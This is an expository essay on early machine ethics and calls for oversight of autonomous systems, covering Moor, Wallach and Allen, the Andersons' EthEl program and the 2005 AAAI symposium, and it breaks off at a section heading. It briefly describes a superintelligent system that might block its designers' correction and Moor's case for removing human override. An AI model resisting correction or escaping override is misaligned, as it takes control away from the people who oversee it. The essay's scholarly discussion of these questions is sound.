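# Machine Ethicists' Calls for Oversight of Autonomous Systems Before 2014

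## Machine ethics, Friendly AI and governance: what the words meant

Machine ethics is research on how to build ethical decision-making into computers and robots. It took shape in the mid-2000s, when a small group of philosophers and computer scientists began to publish under that name and met at a 2005 symposium of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scholarly society for AI research. Much of their work addressed the technical question of whether a program could follow or learn a moral principle. Some of the group, especially Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, also asked where such programs should not be used, who should be responsible for the harm they cause, and what sort of body should oversee them. By 2013 Wallach and the legal scholar Gary Marchant were proposing a committee to coordinate the oversight of emerging technologies.

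In the same years, another group, around the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, worked on how to ensure that an AI much more intelligent than people would be safe for them. Yudkowsky called this project Friendly AI. The two groups had little to do with each other, although their subjects were superficially similar.

In *The Conscience Of The Machine*, a 2009 editorial in Philosophy Now, Wallach gave his own field five names: machine morality, machine ethics, Friendly AI, artificial morality and roboethics. He did not mention that Friendly AI might mean something else. In the same issue, the Dartmouth College philosopher James Moor wrote in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* that he was committed to no particular term, then settled on "robot ethics" and counted software as a kind of robot. The distinctions between these fields are real, but readers of the original papers should expect the terms to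 be used inconsistently.

### Four neighbouring fields

Computer ethics is the oldest of these fields. Moor (1985) defined it as analyzing the social impact of computer technology and forming and justifying policies for its ethical use. He thought its problems typically arise from a "policy vacuum", in which computers give people a new capability and nobody has settled how they ought to use it. Copying is a simple example, mentioned in *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006). The old rules of intellectual property stop fitting once anyone can duplicate a file with no effort, but a person still decides whether to copy it.

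Machine ethics concerns the ethical decisions of machines rather than those of their users. Allen and colleagues imagine a driverless train whose control system has data showing five railway workers on one track and a child on the other, and ask whether the software should take into account that one of them is a child. Because nobody is at the controls, the designers have to settle the answer, or a way of reaching it, beforehand. Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, who organised much of the field's early publishing, drew the same distinction in their 2011 collection, *Machine Ethics*. They wrote that ethics for people who use machines leaves the whole burden with the people, while machine ethics gives the machine principles of its own or a procedure for finding them.

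Robot ethics is about how people should design, build, use and treat robots. The Andersons describe a demonstration video that shows how easily it overlaps with machine ethics. A simple reminder robot asks an elderly woman whether she has taken her medication, has her show it the empty pillbox, and lectures her on the importance of her pills. A relative watches over the internet, and the video gives no hint that the woman knows. Later, when she has guests and sends the robot away, it replies "You don't love me anymore." Robot ethics covers whether a family may watch someone through a robot without telling her, and whether a company may sell lonely people a machine that feigns affection. Machine ethics covers what the robot itself should weigh when a competent adult skips her pills. The Andersons discuss all these questions under one heading.

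Friendly AI is the project of ensuring that an AI of greater than human intelligence has goals that are good for humans. The usual illustration, from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns more and more of the Earth into paperclip factories because its goal includes no reason to stop. If the designers of a driverless train program it wrongly for one junction, they can correct the software afterwards. A system that can outwit its designers might not allow the correction, so the success of Friendly AI depends almost entirely on the goals the system starts with.

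### What "autonomous" and "moral agent" meant

Machine ethicists used "autonomy" in a more modest sense than philosophers, to whom the word suggests free will. Anderson and Anderson call a machine autonomous if, once people have designed it, it carries out a substantial part of its behaviour "without human causal intervention". They contrast an ordinary vacuum cleaner, which a person steers around the room, with a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that finds its own way.

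A cash machine also works unattended, but the Andersons point out that its designers can list in advance everything it might do and build in a safeguard for each case. The designers of a robot that looks after old people cannot, because it will have to balance several ethically significant factors in situations they did not all anticipate. So "autonomous", in this literature, mostly means a system that acts without step-by-step human direction in circumstances its makers could not fully foresee. Wallach and Allen later used "operational morality" for machines whose responses the designers fix beforehand and "functional morality" for machines that must assess the moral side of a situation themselves.

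Allen and colleagues gave an engineering explanation for why the makers of a complex machine can't foresee everything it will do. Hundreds of people contribute to it, different companies and teams build its components, and there may be no person or group who understands how the whole will respond to new inputs. This probably matters more for oversight than any theory about machine minds, because if nobody understands the complete system, there is no obvious person to hold to account when it does harm.

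An artificial moral agent (AMA) is a computer or robot whose choices take moral considerations into account. The term can mislead, because philosophers use "moral agency" to decide whom to hold responsible, and many reserve it for sentient beings with free will. Allen and colleagues set that issue aside. They disagreed among themselves about whether a computer could ever have a mind, but they wanted machines that act "as if they were moral agents".

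Moor's scale of four kinds of agent, which the Andersons summarise, is finer:

- An *ethical impact agent* merely has moral effects. Robot jockeys in Qatar's camel races, for instance, replaced enslaved boys.
- An *implicit ethical agent* behaves acceptably because its programmers built the constraints in, as with a cash machine that does not cheat the customer or an aircraft's autopilot.
- An *explicit ethical agent* would represent the situation, list the possible actions and calculate the best one by some ethical theory, much as a chess program calculates a move.
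- A *full ethical agent* has what people have, or think they have: consciousness, intentionality and free will.

Susan Leigh Anderson regarded the explicit agent as the ultimate goal of machine ethics. Such a machine could choose between two harms, yet no one could sensibly blame it, which raises the problem of who is responsible for the harm.

### The machines of 2005

The technology that prompted these worries was limited. Driverless trains ran at airports and on metro lines in Paris and Copenhagen. On London's Central Line, computers drove the trains through the stations while human drivers stayed in the cab. Allen and colleagues also list robot vacuum cleaners, Sony's toy dog AIBO, robot couriers in hospitals and robot guides in museums, and they note that industrial robots doing repetitive work had already injured and killed people. South Korea had bigger plans. In *Machine Ethics*,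 an article published four years before their book, Anderson and Anderson (2007) reported that the country had enlisted more than 30 companies and 1,000 scientists to put a robot in every home by 2010. In his editorial, Wallach counted the lethal robots that armed forces had sent to Iraq and Afghanistan.

None of these systems reasoned about ethics at all. Wallach and Allen (2009), in *Moral machines*, called the software "ethically blind".

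Allen and colleagues use a story about a credit card to show that machines already make decisions that affect people. Allen drove from Texas to California without using the card until he was nearly at the Pacific coast, where a petrol pump rejected it. The company's computer had flagged his account as suspicious because the purchase was almost 2,000 miles from his home, with no spending in between. Allen telephoned and explained, and a human agent removed the flag. Allen and colleagues then ask how we would feel if an automated medical system refused a relative a life-saving operation. The story also shows that, in this case, the mistake was corrected by a person with the authority to overrule the machine.

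### Before the field had a name

Moor (1979) had raised the question of limits a quarter of a century earlier in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* He first argued that computers make decisions in a fuller sense than a coin toss does. His examples were Arthur Samuel's draughts program, which improved with play until it beat a champion, and MYCIN, a medical program of some 200 rules that recommended antibiotics and could explain its reasons. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found MYCIN's recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases. Moor thought that how good computers would become at making decisions was an empirical question.

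This set Moor against the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who held that nobody should give a computer the work of a judge or a psychiatrist. Weizenbaum argued that even if a computer sometimes reached the correct answer, it would always decide on grounds alien to human concerns. Moor replied that Weizenbaum had confused being an outsider with being incompetent, since a foreign doctor may know better than anyone in a village how to treat the villagers.

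He then considered three rules and rejected each. The first would bar computers from every decision that people would like to make themselves, but a better diagnosis may save lives. The second would bar them from every decision that people make more competently, but some work is so dull or dangerous that a small loss of competence is worth accepting. The third would require that people always be able to override the machine. He imagined computers that drove cars with far fewer deaths than human drivers, and accidents that soared whenever a passenger took over. In that case, he argued, there would be a strong moral case for removing the override. This is a surprisingly early argument against a safeguard that many later authors treated as the minimum.

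Moor still held that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values are, or how to rank them, because those are the standards by which we judge everything else, including the computers. Deborah Johnson, another founder of computer ethics, argues in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'* (2025) that this prohibition is not possible because values are so intertwined with computer decision-making. Her objection is serious for machine ethics, since a program that ranks harms to passengers against harms to track workers has already taken some position on priorities.

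In his last pages, Moor argued that a computer may cause an outcome but is not legally or morally responsible for it: "One cannot sue a computer." He concluded that people therefore have a continuing duty to ask how competent the machine is, how its competence has been shown, and why using a machine is better than using a person in that situation. He warned that economic incentives could easily erode this duty, but he did not say who should enforce it.

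The other precursors were more about the machine than the people supervising it. Peter Danielson's book *Artificial Morality* (1992) was about "virtuous robots for virtual games", programs that play against one another in situations where cooperation and self-interest conflict. According to Allen and colleagues, attempts to implement ethical capacities in AI began with his work.

Rosalind Picard heads the MIT Media Lab's Affective Computing group, which studies machines that recognise or respond to emotion. Her line "The greater the freedom of a machine, the more it will need moral standards" sums up the premise of machine ethics. MIT Media Lab's *Teaching robots right from wrong* takes the line from a magazine feature published long after her 1997 book *Affective Computing*, so it is safer to read it as her general view than as a text from the 1990s. The book did have a chapter on "Potential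 Concerns", which the lab cites in its *Statement of Policy for Research Experiments*.

The closest precursor is "Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent", a 2000 paper by Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser. In an interview in the Austrian Ministry of Defence's *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010), Allen said he was not an ethicist. He worked in the philosophy of science and mind, mostly on animal cognition, and had some postgraduate coursework in AI, so he took his idea to Varner, an ethicist colleague. They started with the technical question of whether a machine could compute the ethical theories of Kant or Bentham.

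The paper also proposed judging the result with a Moral Turing Test. Alan Turing's test asks whether a judge in conversation can tell a machine from a person. In the moral version, the judge reads pairs of descriptions of morally significant acts, one act by a human and the other by an AMA, with no clue to which is which. The machine fails if the judge picks it out more often than chance. Allen and his co-authors saw a flaw in this test, since people often behave badly and a machine that merely matches them may not be good enough.

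### The people

Allen was a professor of history and philosophy of science and of cognitive science at Indiana University, Bloomington. Wallach lectured at Yale's Interdisciplinary Center for Bioethics, where he chaired a research group on technology and ethics. He had a master's degree in education and had worked in computer consulting through the 1980s and 1990s. Iva Smit, their co-author on several papers, was an independent consultant in the Netherlands with a doctorate in organisational and health psychology, who advised multinational firms on AI-based decision systems. Michael Anderson was a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and Susan Leigh Anderson was a philosopher at the University of Connecticut. Moor, the most senior of them, had been at Dartmouth since 1972 and edited the journal *Minds and Machines* from 2001 to 2010.

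On the Friendly AI side, Yudkowsky held no university post. He worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a non-profit he had helped found in 2000, which changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. Bostrom ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and later wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought the community's concerns to a wide public.

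### Governance, and where the ethics should go

Governance covers all the means of steering a technology, from a laboratory's own habits to legislation, so it is broader than government. Within it, hard law consists of binding statutes and regulations that public authorities enforce. Soft law includes standards, codes of conduct, professional rules, insurance terms and similar norms that the state does not directly enforce. For a driverless metro, a statute requiring an attendant on every train would be hard law, while an engineering society's standard for testing the brakes or an insurer's refusal to cover a line without a remote stop would be soft law.

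Governance can also come from an operator's own choices. The London Underground first tested driverless trains in April 1964. Rail workers feared for their jobs and passengers did not quite believe the safety claims, so, as Allen and colleagues recount, London Transport continued to have human drivers take the trains through the stations. That choice, made under pressure, shaped the technology for decades.

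Machine ethicists had a good reason to look for alternatives to constant human control. Anderson and Anderson argued that people cannot micromanage an autonomous machine without losing the benefit of having one, so its safeguards must be built in. Allen and colleagues went further, predicting that a capacity for moral decisions would allow people to use machines in settings that would otherwise seem too risky. On this view, improving a machine's ethics is a reason to relax external restrictions on it.

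The same authors also set limits. The Andersons thought it unwise to build machines that act autonomously in situations where ethicists disagree about how a machine should behave, and Susan Leigh Anderson wanted to begin with programs that only advise people. Some contributors to their book, including Bruce McLaren, did not want machines to make ethical decisions at all. Allen and colleagues wrote that if people cannot develop or manage artificial moral agents, the answer is more human intervention. These are recommendations to developers, and a developer with a product to sell could ignore them.

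## The AAAI symposium of 2005 and the first ethical programs

Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson did much to establish machine ethics as a field, but they did not coin the term. In *Robot Be Good*, an article for Scientific American, Anderson and Anderson (2010) credited J. Storrs Hall with introducing it in 2000, while Wikipedia's editors trace it to Mitchell Waldrop in 1987. Their own contribution began in 2004 with "Towards Machine Ethics", a paper they wrote with Chris Armen for a workshop at AAAI's conference in San Jose. They proposed programming ethical principles into robots.

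Most people at the time thought machine ethics was science fiction, according to the published interview *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021). Michael Anderson said that he and his colleagues kept to immediate, practical problems, hoping to persuade the sceptics. They wanted to show that a system can raise ethical concerns long before it is fully autonomous, and that a program can compute ethics well enough to guide a machine's behaviour.

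AAAI held a symposium on machine ethics in autumn 2005. The Andersons chaired it and edited the papers with Armen, and a National Science Foundation grant paid for part of their work. The proceedings contain 19 papers and a preface (AAAI, 2005). The reviewers rejected a paper on superintelligent machines by Bill Hibbard, who responded in *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*.

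Several contributors published again in the July/August 2006 issue of IEEE Intelligent Systems, a special issue on machine ethics that the Andersons edited. Their Cambridge University Press collection followed in 2011. One of its five parts contains essays by Drew McDermott, Blay Whitby, Luciano Floridi and others, who raised problems that the field would have to solve.

AAAI does not appear to have held another meeting devoted to machine ethics before 2014, but the subject returned as a small part of meetings on elder care. According to the Moral Machines blog post *Machine Ethics Panel at the AAAI 2008 Fall Symposium* (2008), panellists at a symposium on AI in eldercare in Arlington, Virginia, called for an ethical dimension in such technologies. The contents list in the dblp bibliography's *AAAI Fall Symposium 2008* (2008) includes the Andersons' paper on EthEl, their medication-reminder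 program. They presented another paper, *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics* (2011), at an AAAI workshop on human-robot interaction in elder care.

### How much the 2005 papers left to people

The contributors in 2005 disagreed about how much a machine should decide. The Andersons and Armen had the simplest program that chooses for itself. It turned hedonistic act utilitarianism, the theory that the right action produces the greatest total pleasure minus displeasure for everyone affected, into arithmetic. For each person, the program multiplies the intensity of the pleasure or displeasure (from 2 to −2) by its duration in days and its probability, then adds up the results:

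total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability)

Suppose an action has a 50% chance of giving one person mild pleasure (1) for two days and a 25% chance of giving another person strong displeasure (−2) for one day. The first person contributes 1 and the second −0.5, so the action scores 0.5. The program scores every alternative the same way and picks the action with the highest score.

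Anderson and Anderson argued in their 2007 article that a machine could follow this theory better than people do, because it makes fewer arithmetic mistakes, has no friends to favour and can consider more options. They did not recommend the theory, because it can sacrifice one person for a greater total. It also poses a problem for oversight, because whoever supplies the intensities and probabilities largely decides the outcome.

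Bruce McLaren had built two programs, Truth-Teller and SIROCCO. Truth-Teller compares two cases in which someone must decide whether to tell the truth, and lists the reasons that apply to both or more strongly to one. SIROCCO takes a new dilemma in engineering ethics and retrieves earlier cases and principles that bear on it. It was good at finding relevant cases but did worse than an ethical review board given the same task. Both programs leave the judgement to the human reader because McLaren thought ethical problems were too ill-defined for deduction. The Andersons suggested that this view might be too pessimistic for narrow domains.

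Selmer Bringsjord, Konstantine Arkoudas and Paul Bello of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute wanted machines to act, but only with a proof. Their symposium paper used deontic logic, which formalises reasoning about what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, then set out the general method:

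1. Human overseers choose an ethical code.
2. Logicians translate the code into formulas. They add formulas for general truths, such as how moments of time are ordered, and for local facts, such as the floor plan of the hospital.
3. For every meaningful action, there must be a proof that the code permits it. The robot must also perform every relevant action that the code makes obligatory, apart from ties and conflicts.

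If a hospital's code forbids withholding pain medication in some circumstance, then no robot there withholds it.

People do more in this scheme than the list suggests. Bringsjord and colleagues chose a style of proof close to the way mathematicians and philosophers argue, so that overseers could follow it, and they wanted explanations in ordinary English. When the logic cannot settle a question, people step in, using software that lets them query the system and reason about its reasoning.

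Bringsjord and colleagues preferred proof to testing because a machine that has passed every test may still fail the next time. Testing does have that limit, but a proof only shows that an action conforms to the code and to the stated facts. If the records leave out a patient's allergy, the robot can prove that a harmful injection is permitted. The method doesn't restrain the overseers either. Bringsjord and colleagues took no side among ethical theories and let overseers blend them, for instance by combining a utilitarian rule for painkiller doses with a duty-based one for mercy killing. Their sample rule for warfare protects non-combatants "save perhaps for certain very special cases", and whoever writes the code decides which cases those are. An Air Force research laboratory supported the work.

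Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki of Hokkaido University explained in *What Statistics Could Do for Ethics?* (2005) that from the start they had wanted to make programs they could not fully control. They were preparing software that would let housework robots search the Japanese web for what people usually do and how they feel about it. To judge whether something is good, the program compares how often people write about it using "liked" or "loved" with how often they use "disliked" or "hated", and gives the stronger words 1.3 times the weight. It found that most Japanese people like beer, but that negative opinions dominate for "warm beer". If the owner says he is cold, the robot looks up what people usually do about that, checks which of those things it can do, and proposes one.

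When the robot was alone or with small children, it would have to decide for itself, and common sense drawn from the web was supposed to work as a "safety valve". Rzepka and Araki planned to simulate a small flat and send intruders into it. Their experiments so far suggested that the robot would call the emergency services. They asked, but did not answer, whether an intruder hurt by the robot could sue the owner or the programmer, and whether he could sue anyone if, in effect, most of society had chosen the action.

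They offered a second safeguard, which is hard to take seriously as a general method. The web held about 40.9 times more information on what to do about a cut finger than on what to do when one rules the world, so a program could use a threshold to ignore peculiar ideas. They suggested that it may be safer for a machine to imitate "millions not few", but this depends on the millions being right. They acknowledged that the majority can be wrong and thought such errors harmless, citing the height of Mount Everest. However, prejudice against a group of people is also a common error, and it does harm.

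Moor had written in 1979 that nobody can sue a computer. David Calverley's paper, *Additional Thoughts Concerning the Legal Status of a Nonbiological Machine*, was about whether the law could treat a machine as a person. Calverley argued that law rests on folk psychology, our everyday habit of explaining what people do by their beliefs and intentions. If a machine had intentions in this sense, there would be a principled case for making it a legal person. The law already recognises corporations as persons, and Calverley also discussed slavery, under which human beings were property. He concluded that intentionality could support at least one part of the argument for legal personhood.

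He was writing about status, but his question also bears on who pays for an accident. People can sue a legal person, so if a reminder robot were one, its manufacturer might tell an injured patient to sue the robot, which would have no money unless someone had insured it. Legal personhood could therefore make it harder to hold anyone to account, depending on what rules came with it.

Steve Torrance, in *A Robust View of Machine Ethics*, doubted that a machine could be a full ethical agent. He held that only organic beings are genuinely sentient, and that only sentient beings can be subjects of moral concern or moral appraisal. If he was right, it makes no sense to blame a robot, and only people can be responsible for what it does. Two other titles in the proceedings, *Machine Ethics and Human Ethics: A Critical View* and Christopher Grau's *There is no I in Robot*, suggest further resistance.

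Moor's paper presented an early version of his scale of ethical agents, with one category that he later dropped. The Andersons guessed that he dropped it because it is controversial whether machines developed by people can be truly autonomous. He placed merely normative agents, such as theorem-proving programs, below all the ethical ones. We can judge normative agents only by how well they do their job. Moor thought that everyone should accept the need for implicit ethical agents, whose programmers have built in the constraints, because building them in is just good software engineering. He was more cautious about explicit agents, which calculate the right action themselves, warning that people understand ethics and learning only in part and that computers lack common sense.

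Susan Leigh Anderson thinks the important difference between implicit and explicit agents is that an explicit agent can justify itself. An implicit agent, such as a cash machine that does not cheat, cannot cite a principle, so a customer who wants a reason has to ask the bank. An explicit agent could name the principle behind its action, and an overseer could then dispute it.

### Would ethical machines need less oversight?

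The organisers presented the symposium as an answer to public worry. They called machine ethics "key to alleviating concerns with autonomous systems" and suggested that autonomous machines without an ethical dimension might be "at the root of all fear concerning machine intelligence". In 2007 the Andersons added that whether society lets researchers build autonomous machines may depend on the machines' safeguards. They were arguing against Bill Joy, whose widely read essay of 2000 had urged people to give up dangerous technologies. The Andersons thought machine ethics was more realistic, partly because society might be unable to stop every researcher.

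The organisers assumed that people fear misconduct by the machine itself. Some do, and the Andersons pointed to films such as *2001* and *The Matrix*. But the London rail workers of 1964 feared for their jobs, and a robot that behaved ethically could still take those jobs. An elderly woman whose relative watches her through a robot might also object to the relative's conduct rather than the robot's.

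They also assumed that good principles would lead to good actions. The Andersons said their main concern was the ethical decision, not how a machine would gather the information for it. Bad information is a likely cause of harm in a hospital or a driverless train, so even a machine with excellent principles would need someone to test its sensors.

Their best argument is that a machine working from explicit principles can tell a doctor or a relative why it did something, and people are more likely to trust a machine they can question. Such a machine can also apply its principles to situations nobody foresaw. But the explanation is reassuring only if it matches what the program really did, and most people can't check that. An independent inspector could, so the argument seems to support outside oversight more than it removes the need for it.

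The Andersons did not claim that ethical machines would make oversight unnecessary. They wrote of principles that "we insist should be incorporated into such machines", but did not say who would be in a position to insist. When critics wondered who would deploy such systems given the high risk of liability, the Andersons replied that the liability already existed and that machine ethics was a way to reduce it. On this account, the people who deploy the machine remain liable. In the 2011 collection, they also quoted Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering, which warned against leaving programmers to decide ethical issues in smart homes.

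### EthEl, the medication-reminder program

The Andersons' program MedEthEx gave advice on a single type of medical dilemma, in which a patient has refused a treatment and a health-care worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. A person could ignore that advice. Their program EthEl applied the same principle to medication reminders, but it acted on its own conclusions about whether to remind the patient and, after a refusal, whether to notify an overseer.

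Both programs balance three duties from biomedical ethics:

- *Nonmaleficence*: do not harm the patient. For EthEl, this means preventing the harm that would come from a missed dose.
- *Beneficence*: promote the patient's welfare.
- *Respect for autonomy*: do not interfere with a competent patient's own decisions.

These are prima facie duties, so a stronger duty can override any of them in a particular case. Each possible action receives a score for each duty, from +2 (full satisfaction) to −2 (severe violation). The Andersons wanted a machine to find a rule for cases in which the duties conflict.

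The Andersons used inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that produces explicit rules. With these scores, the dilemma has only 18 possible cases in which one action is better than the other. The Andersons gave the program four of them, and made four counterexamples by swapping the better action with the worse. The program began with the hypothesis that every action is preferable to every other, then narrowed it until it fitted all four examples and none of the counterexamples. The resulting principle was that a health-care worker should challenge a patient's refusal if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would violate nonmaleficence to any degree or severely violate beneficence. According to the Andersons, nobody had stated this principle explicitly before. It gave the correct answer in the other 14 cases.

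The Andersons took the correct answers for the test from a discussion of similar cases in a 1989 book by Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and assumed that bioethicists agreed with those answers. So the test showed that the program could extend one consistent set of judgements from four cases to 14 more, but not that the judgements were right.

An overseer, typically a doctor, gives EthEl the time of the dose, the greatest harm that missing it could cause, how long that harm takes to develop, the greatest benefit of taking it, and how long until that benefit is lost. The program changes the scores as time passes. It subtracts the scores for not notifying from the scores for notifying and checks whether the differences are large enough to justify notifying.

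The Andersons' 2007 and 2010 articles both describe the rule in words, so the thresholds and autonomy scores in this invented example are assumptions that fit the wording. Suppose the program notifies the doctor when notifying scores at least 1 point higher than not notifying on nonmaleficence, or at least 3 points higher on beneficence, provided that it scores no more than 2 points lower on autonomy. Notifying scores −1 for autonomy and not notifying scores +1, a difference of exactly 2 points, so the autonomy condition is met.

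A woman refuses her ten o'clock pill. The doctor has entered a maximum harm of 2, which develops over eight hours, and a maximum benefit of 1, which disappears over the same period. The harm grows by 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25 an hour. Each hour, the program adds 0.25 to the nonmaleficence score for notifying and subtracts 0.25 from the score for not notifying, so the gap between them widens by 0.5. The same calculation for the benefit (1 ÷ 8 = 0.125) widens the gap between the benefit scores by 0.25 an hour.

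| Time | Nonmaleficence if EthEl notifies | Nonmaleficence if it does not | Gap | Beneficence gap | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Accept the refusal |
| 11:00 | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | Accept the refusal |
| 12:00 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | Notify the doctor |

At noon the harm gap reaches 1, and the robot e-mails the doctor. If the doctor had entered a maximum harm of 1, the robot would send the e-mail at two in the afternoon. If there were no possible harm, it would never send the e-mail, because the benefit gap reaches only 2 after eight hours.

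The Andersons put the principle into Nao, a small humanoid robot from the French company Aldebaran Robotics. Nao could find the patient, walk over with the medicine, talk to her, and e-mail the overseer. The Andersons believed it was the first robot to use an ethical principle to determine its actions.

EthEl is much less intrusive than the reminder robot in the demonstration video the Andersons had criticised. It doesn't lecture, and it leaves the patient alone until something important is at stake. The doctor also keeps a good deal of control, since her estimates determine when the alarm goes off and she decides how to respond. But she doesn't hear about a refusal until the program determines that she should, and the program can't detect an error in her figure for harm. A hospital that used EthEl would need someone to check the estimates and someone to read the e-mails.

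The two versions of the principle also differ on when the robot should challenge a patient's refusal. The 2007 version allowed a challenge only if the refusal was not fully autonomous. In their 2010 version, Anderson and Anderson assume the patient is a competent adult, and the robot should challenge a refusal whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. A competent woman who freely refuses her pills could therefore keep refusing them under the 2007 version, but the robot would report her under the 2010 one. The Andersons did not explain the change, which may only be a simplification for a popular magazine.

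In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim (2018) criticised the Andersons' approach. They argued that a system built on intuitions must deal with conflicting intuitions, and that their own method, which derives principles from the logical consistency of an agent's reasons, better explains when to respect autonomy.

### Where the Andersons would not let machines decide

In 2007 the Andersons treated moral disagreement mainly as a gap in the theory. They accepted that nobody could yet give machines principles to resolve every dispute, but hoped that the behaviour they cared about would not fall into too many disputed areas. By 2010 they argued that machines should not be allowed to make autonomous decisions at all where ethicists disagree about what is permissible, and they repeated this in the 2011 collection.

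This is a limit on deployment, because programming alone can't satisfy it. An engineer can improve EthEl's scores or its learning method, but the rule is about whether anyone should switch on such a machine in, say, a ward where doctors and families disagree about ending treatment. EthEl can't determine that, because its principle came from cases on which the Andersons assumed that ethicists agreed, and it would calculate an answer for a disputed case in the same way. Somebody outside the machine has to decide beforehand whether there is enough agreement and be able to keep the machine out if there isn't, but the Andersons gave nobody that power.

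How much the rule forbids depends on how often ethicists agree. In *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, Anderson and Anderson expected a consensus in many of the areas where people are likely to use autonomous systems. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) gave the reason that people will probably find it easier to agree on how machines should treat them than on how they should treat each other. This is plausible for a reminder robot but much less so for a weapon, since people disagree about whether a machine should make the decision to kill at all.

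The Andersons later tested GenEth, a program that works out principles through dialogue with ethicists, by putting 140 questions to a panel of ethicists. The panel agreed with the program on 123, or 88%. That is high for ethics, but the 17 disagreements were in cases the Andersons had chosen, and they did not say what level of agreement would be enough to let a machine act.

For disputed areas, one alternative would be a program that only advises people. Susan Leigh Anderson had recommended starting with advisers for a different reason. Before a machine could act on moral principles, people would have to settle whether its own interests count when harms and benefits are weighed, and she thought they would find that very difficult. A program that advises human beings on how to treat other human beings avoids the question.

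In the 2021 interview, Michael Anderson was similarly cautious about deep learning systems, which learn from large amounts of data in ways that people can't easily inspect. He found it difficult to see how anyone could guarantee that they would behave ethically, and thought they were unlikely to be acceptable without that guarantee.

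## Allen, Wallach and Smit on autonomy and regulation, 2006–2009

The Andersons wanted to keep machines out of disputed areas but did not say who would do it. Colin Allen, Wendell Wallach and Iva Smit started from a different concern about control, that the makers of a complex machine can't predict everything it will do. They set out what they thought should follow in "Why Machine Ethics?", their article for the 2006 special issue. Wallach and Allen developed the argument in *Moral Machines*, which Oxford University Press published in November 2008 with the date 2009.

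### From unpredictable machines to moral ones

Allen and colleagues expected the benefits of autonomous machines to outweigh the costs, and they dismissed the idea that robots would enslave or exterminate people. But they thought some software already routinely broke ethical standards. A search engine, for instance, might collect legally private data without the user's knowledge.

Allen, Wallach and Smit began with the problem that no single person or team may understand all of a large system. Computer ethicists such as Helen Nissenbaum had encouraged engineers to notice the values they build into their products. Allen and colleagues welcomed this but thought it insufficient, because an engineer can examine the values in her own component and still not know what the whole machine will do.

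Allen and colleagues next considered product safety. A toaster that short-circuits and starts a fire is defective, and its designers may be at fault, but an autonomous system can do harm while every part of it works. The computer that blocked Allen's credit card, leaving him unable to buy petrol, presumably did what its programmers intended. They conceded that a machine that causes harm unknowingly may be no more blameworthy than the toaster, but thought this gave too little protection to the people it might hurt. They concluded that a system meant to minimise harm must be able to recognise harmful consequences and choose its actions accordingly.

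I don't think the conclusion quite follows from the first two steps. 

Engineers can also respond to unpredictability by testing the machine more, keeping it in simpler surroundings or having a person watch it. If they can't predict how a system of many parts will behave, adding an ethical part may make it even harder to predict.

Allen and colleagues partly recognised the difficulty. They described engineers who might treat ethics as another set of constraints on a program, as specific as "Obey posted speed limits" or as general as "Never cause harm to a human being". Such a machine would behave inoffensively as long as its designers had foreseen the kind of situation it was in. But the reason for wanting moral machines was that designers could not foresee every situation, so these constraints leave much of the original problem unsolved.

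Their case is strongest for very fast systems. Wallach and Allen's main example in the book is the American power blackout of 2003, in which software at the power plants activated shutdown procedures and left people almost no time to intervene. A supervisor cannot help if the decision is over before she has read the alarm, so protection has to be built into the machine or the network around it.

Peter Danielson, whose *Artificial Morality* predated the field, reviewed Wallach and Allen's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews in 2009 and thought they stretched the power grid example too far. They use the word "(ro)bots" for both physical robots and software, including data-mining programs that collect personal information from the web. Danielson pointed out that a power grid may have no time to wait for a human decision, but a data-mining company does. He saw no excuse for such a company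 to avoid the cost of human oversight.

### Whether to wait, and how to go back

Allen, Wallach and Smit raised questions about governance as well as about Kant and Bentham in "Why Machine Ethics?". They asked who or what should be responsible if an artificial moral agent does something harmful or illegal, and whether researchers should put the project on hold until this is settled. They left the question of a pause open, but other passages suggest that they would not have favoured one. They called the design of such agents "necessary and inevitable" and wrote that autonomous systems were coming "whether we like it or not".

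A pause until liability was fully settled might never end, because courts mostly work out liability for a new product after it has injured someone. But a legislature could settle the basics beforehand, for example by requiring the manufacturer to pay unless the owner had misused the machine, and requiring every owner to carry insurance. Allen and colleagues did not discuss a shorter pause, lasting only until such rules were in place.

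Allen, Wallach and Smit also advised falling back on more human intervention if people can't develop or manage artificial moral agents. Wallach repeated this advice almost word for word in 2008.

This is sensible, but it assumes that people are still there to take over. Human drivers remained in the cabs of London's Central Line trains, so the Underground could probably return to manual driving without much trouble. A railway that never had drivers would have to recruit and train them, perhaps while its trains stood idle. Somebody would also have to decide that the limit had been reached, and the operator has a reason to delay that decision because automation saves it money on staff. Allen and colleagues quote the Copenhagen Metro's head of safety, who maintained that automatic trains were already safe and coped with disruption more flexibly, but they felt sure that most passengers would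 still want human judgement in some crises.

They also asked whether a machine should hand control to people when every option it can find would hurt someone, and whether it would be autonomous enough if it did. Danielson, who found this last question in *Moral Machines* as well, thought it combined two others: whether the machine is autonomous enough to do its job well, and whether it meets the definition of an artificial moral agent. Only the first of these should matter to a hospital or its patients. Danielson suspected that defining the field by autonomy biased its members towards autonomous solutions.

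### The chart in *Moral Machines*

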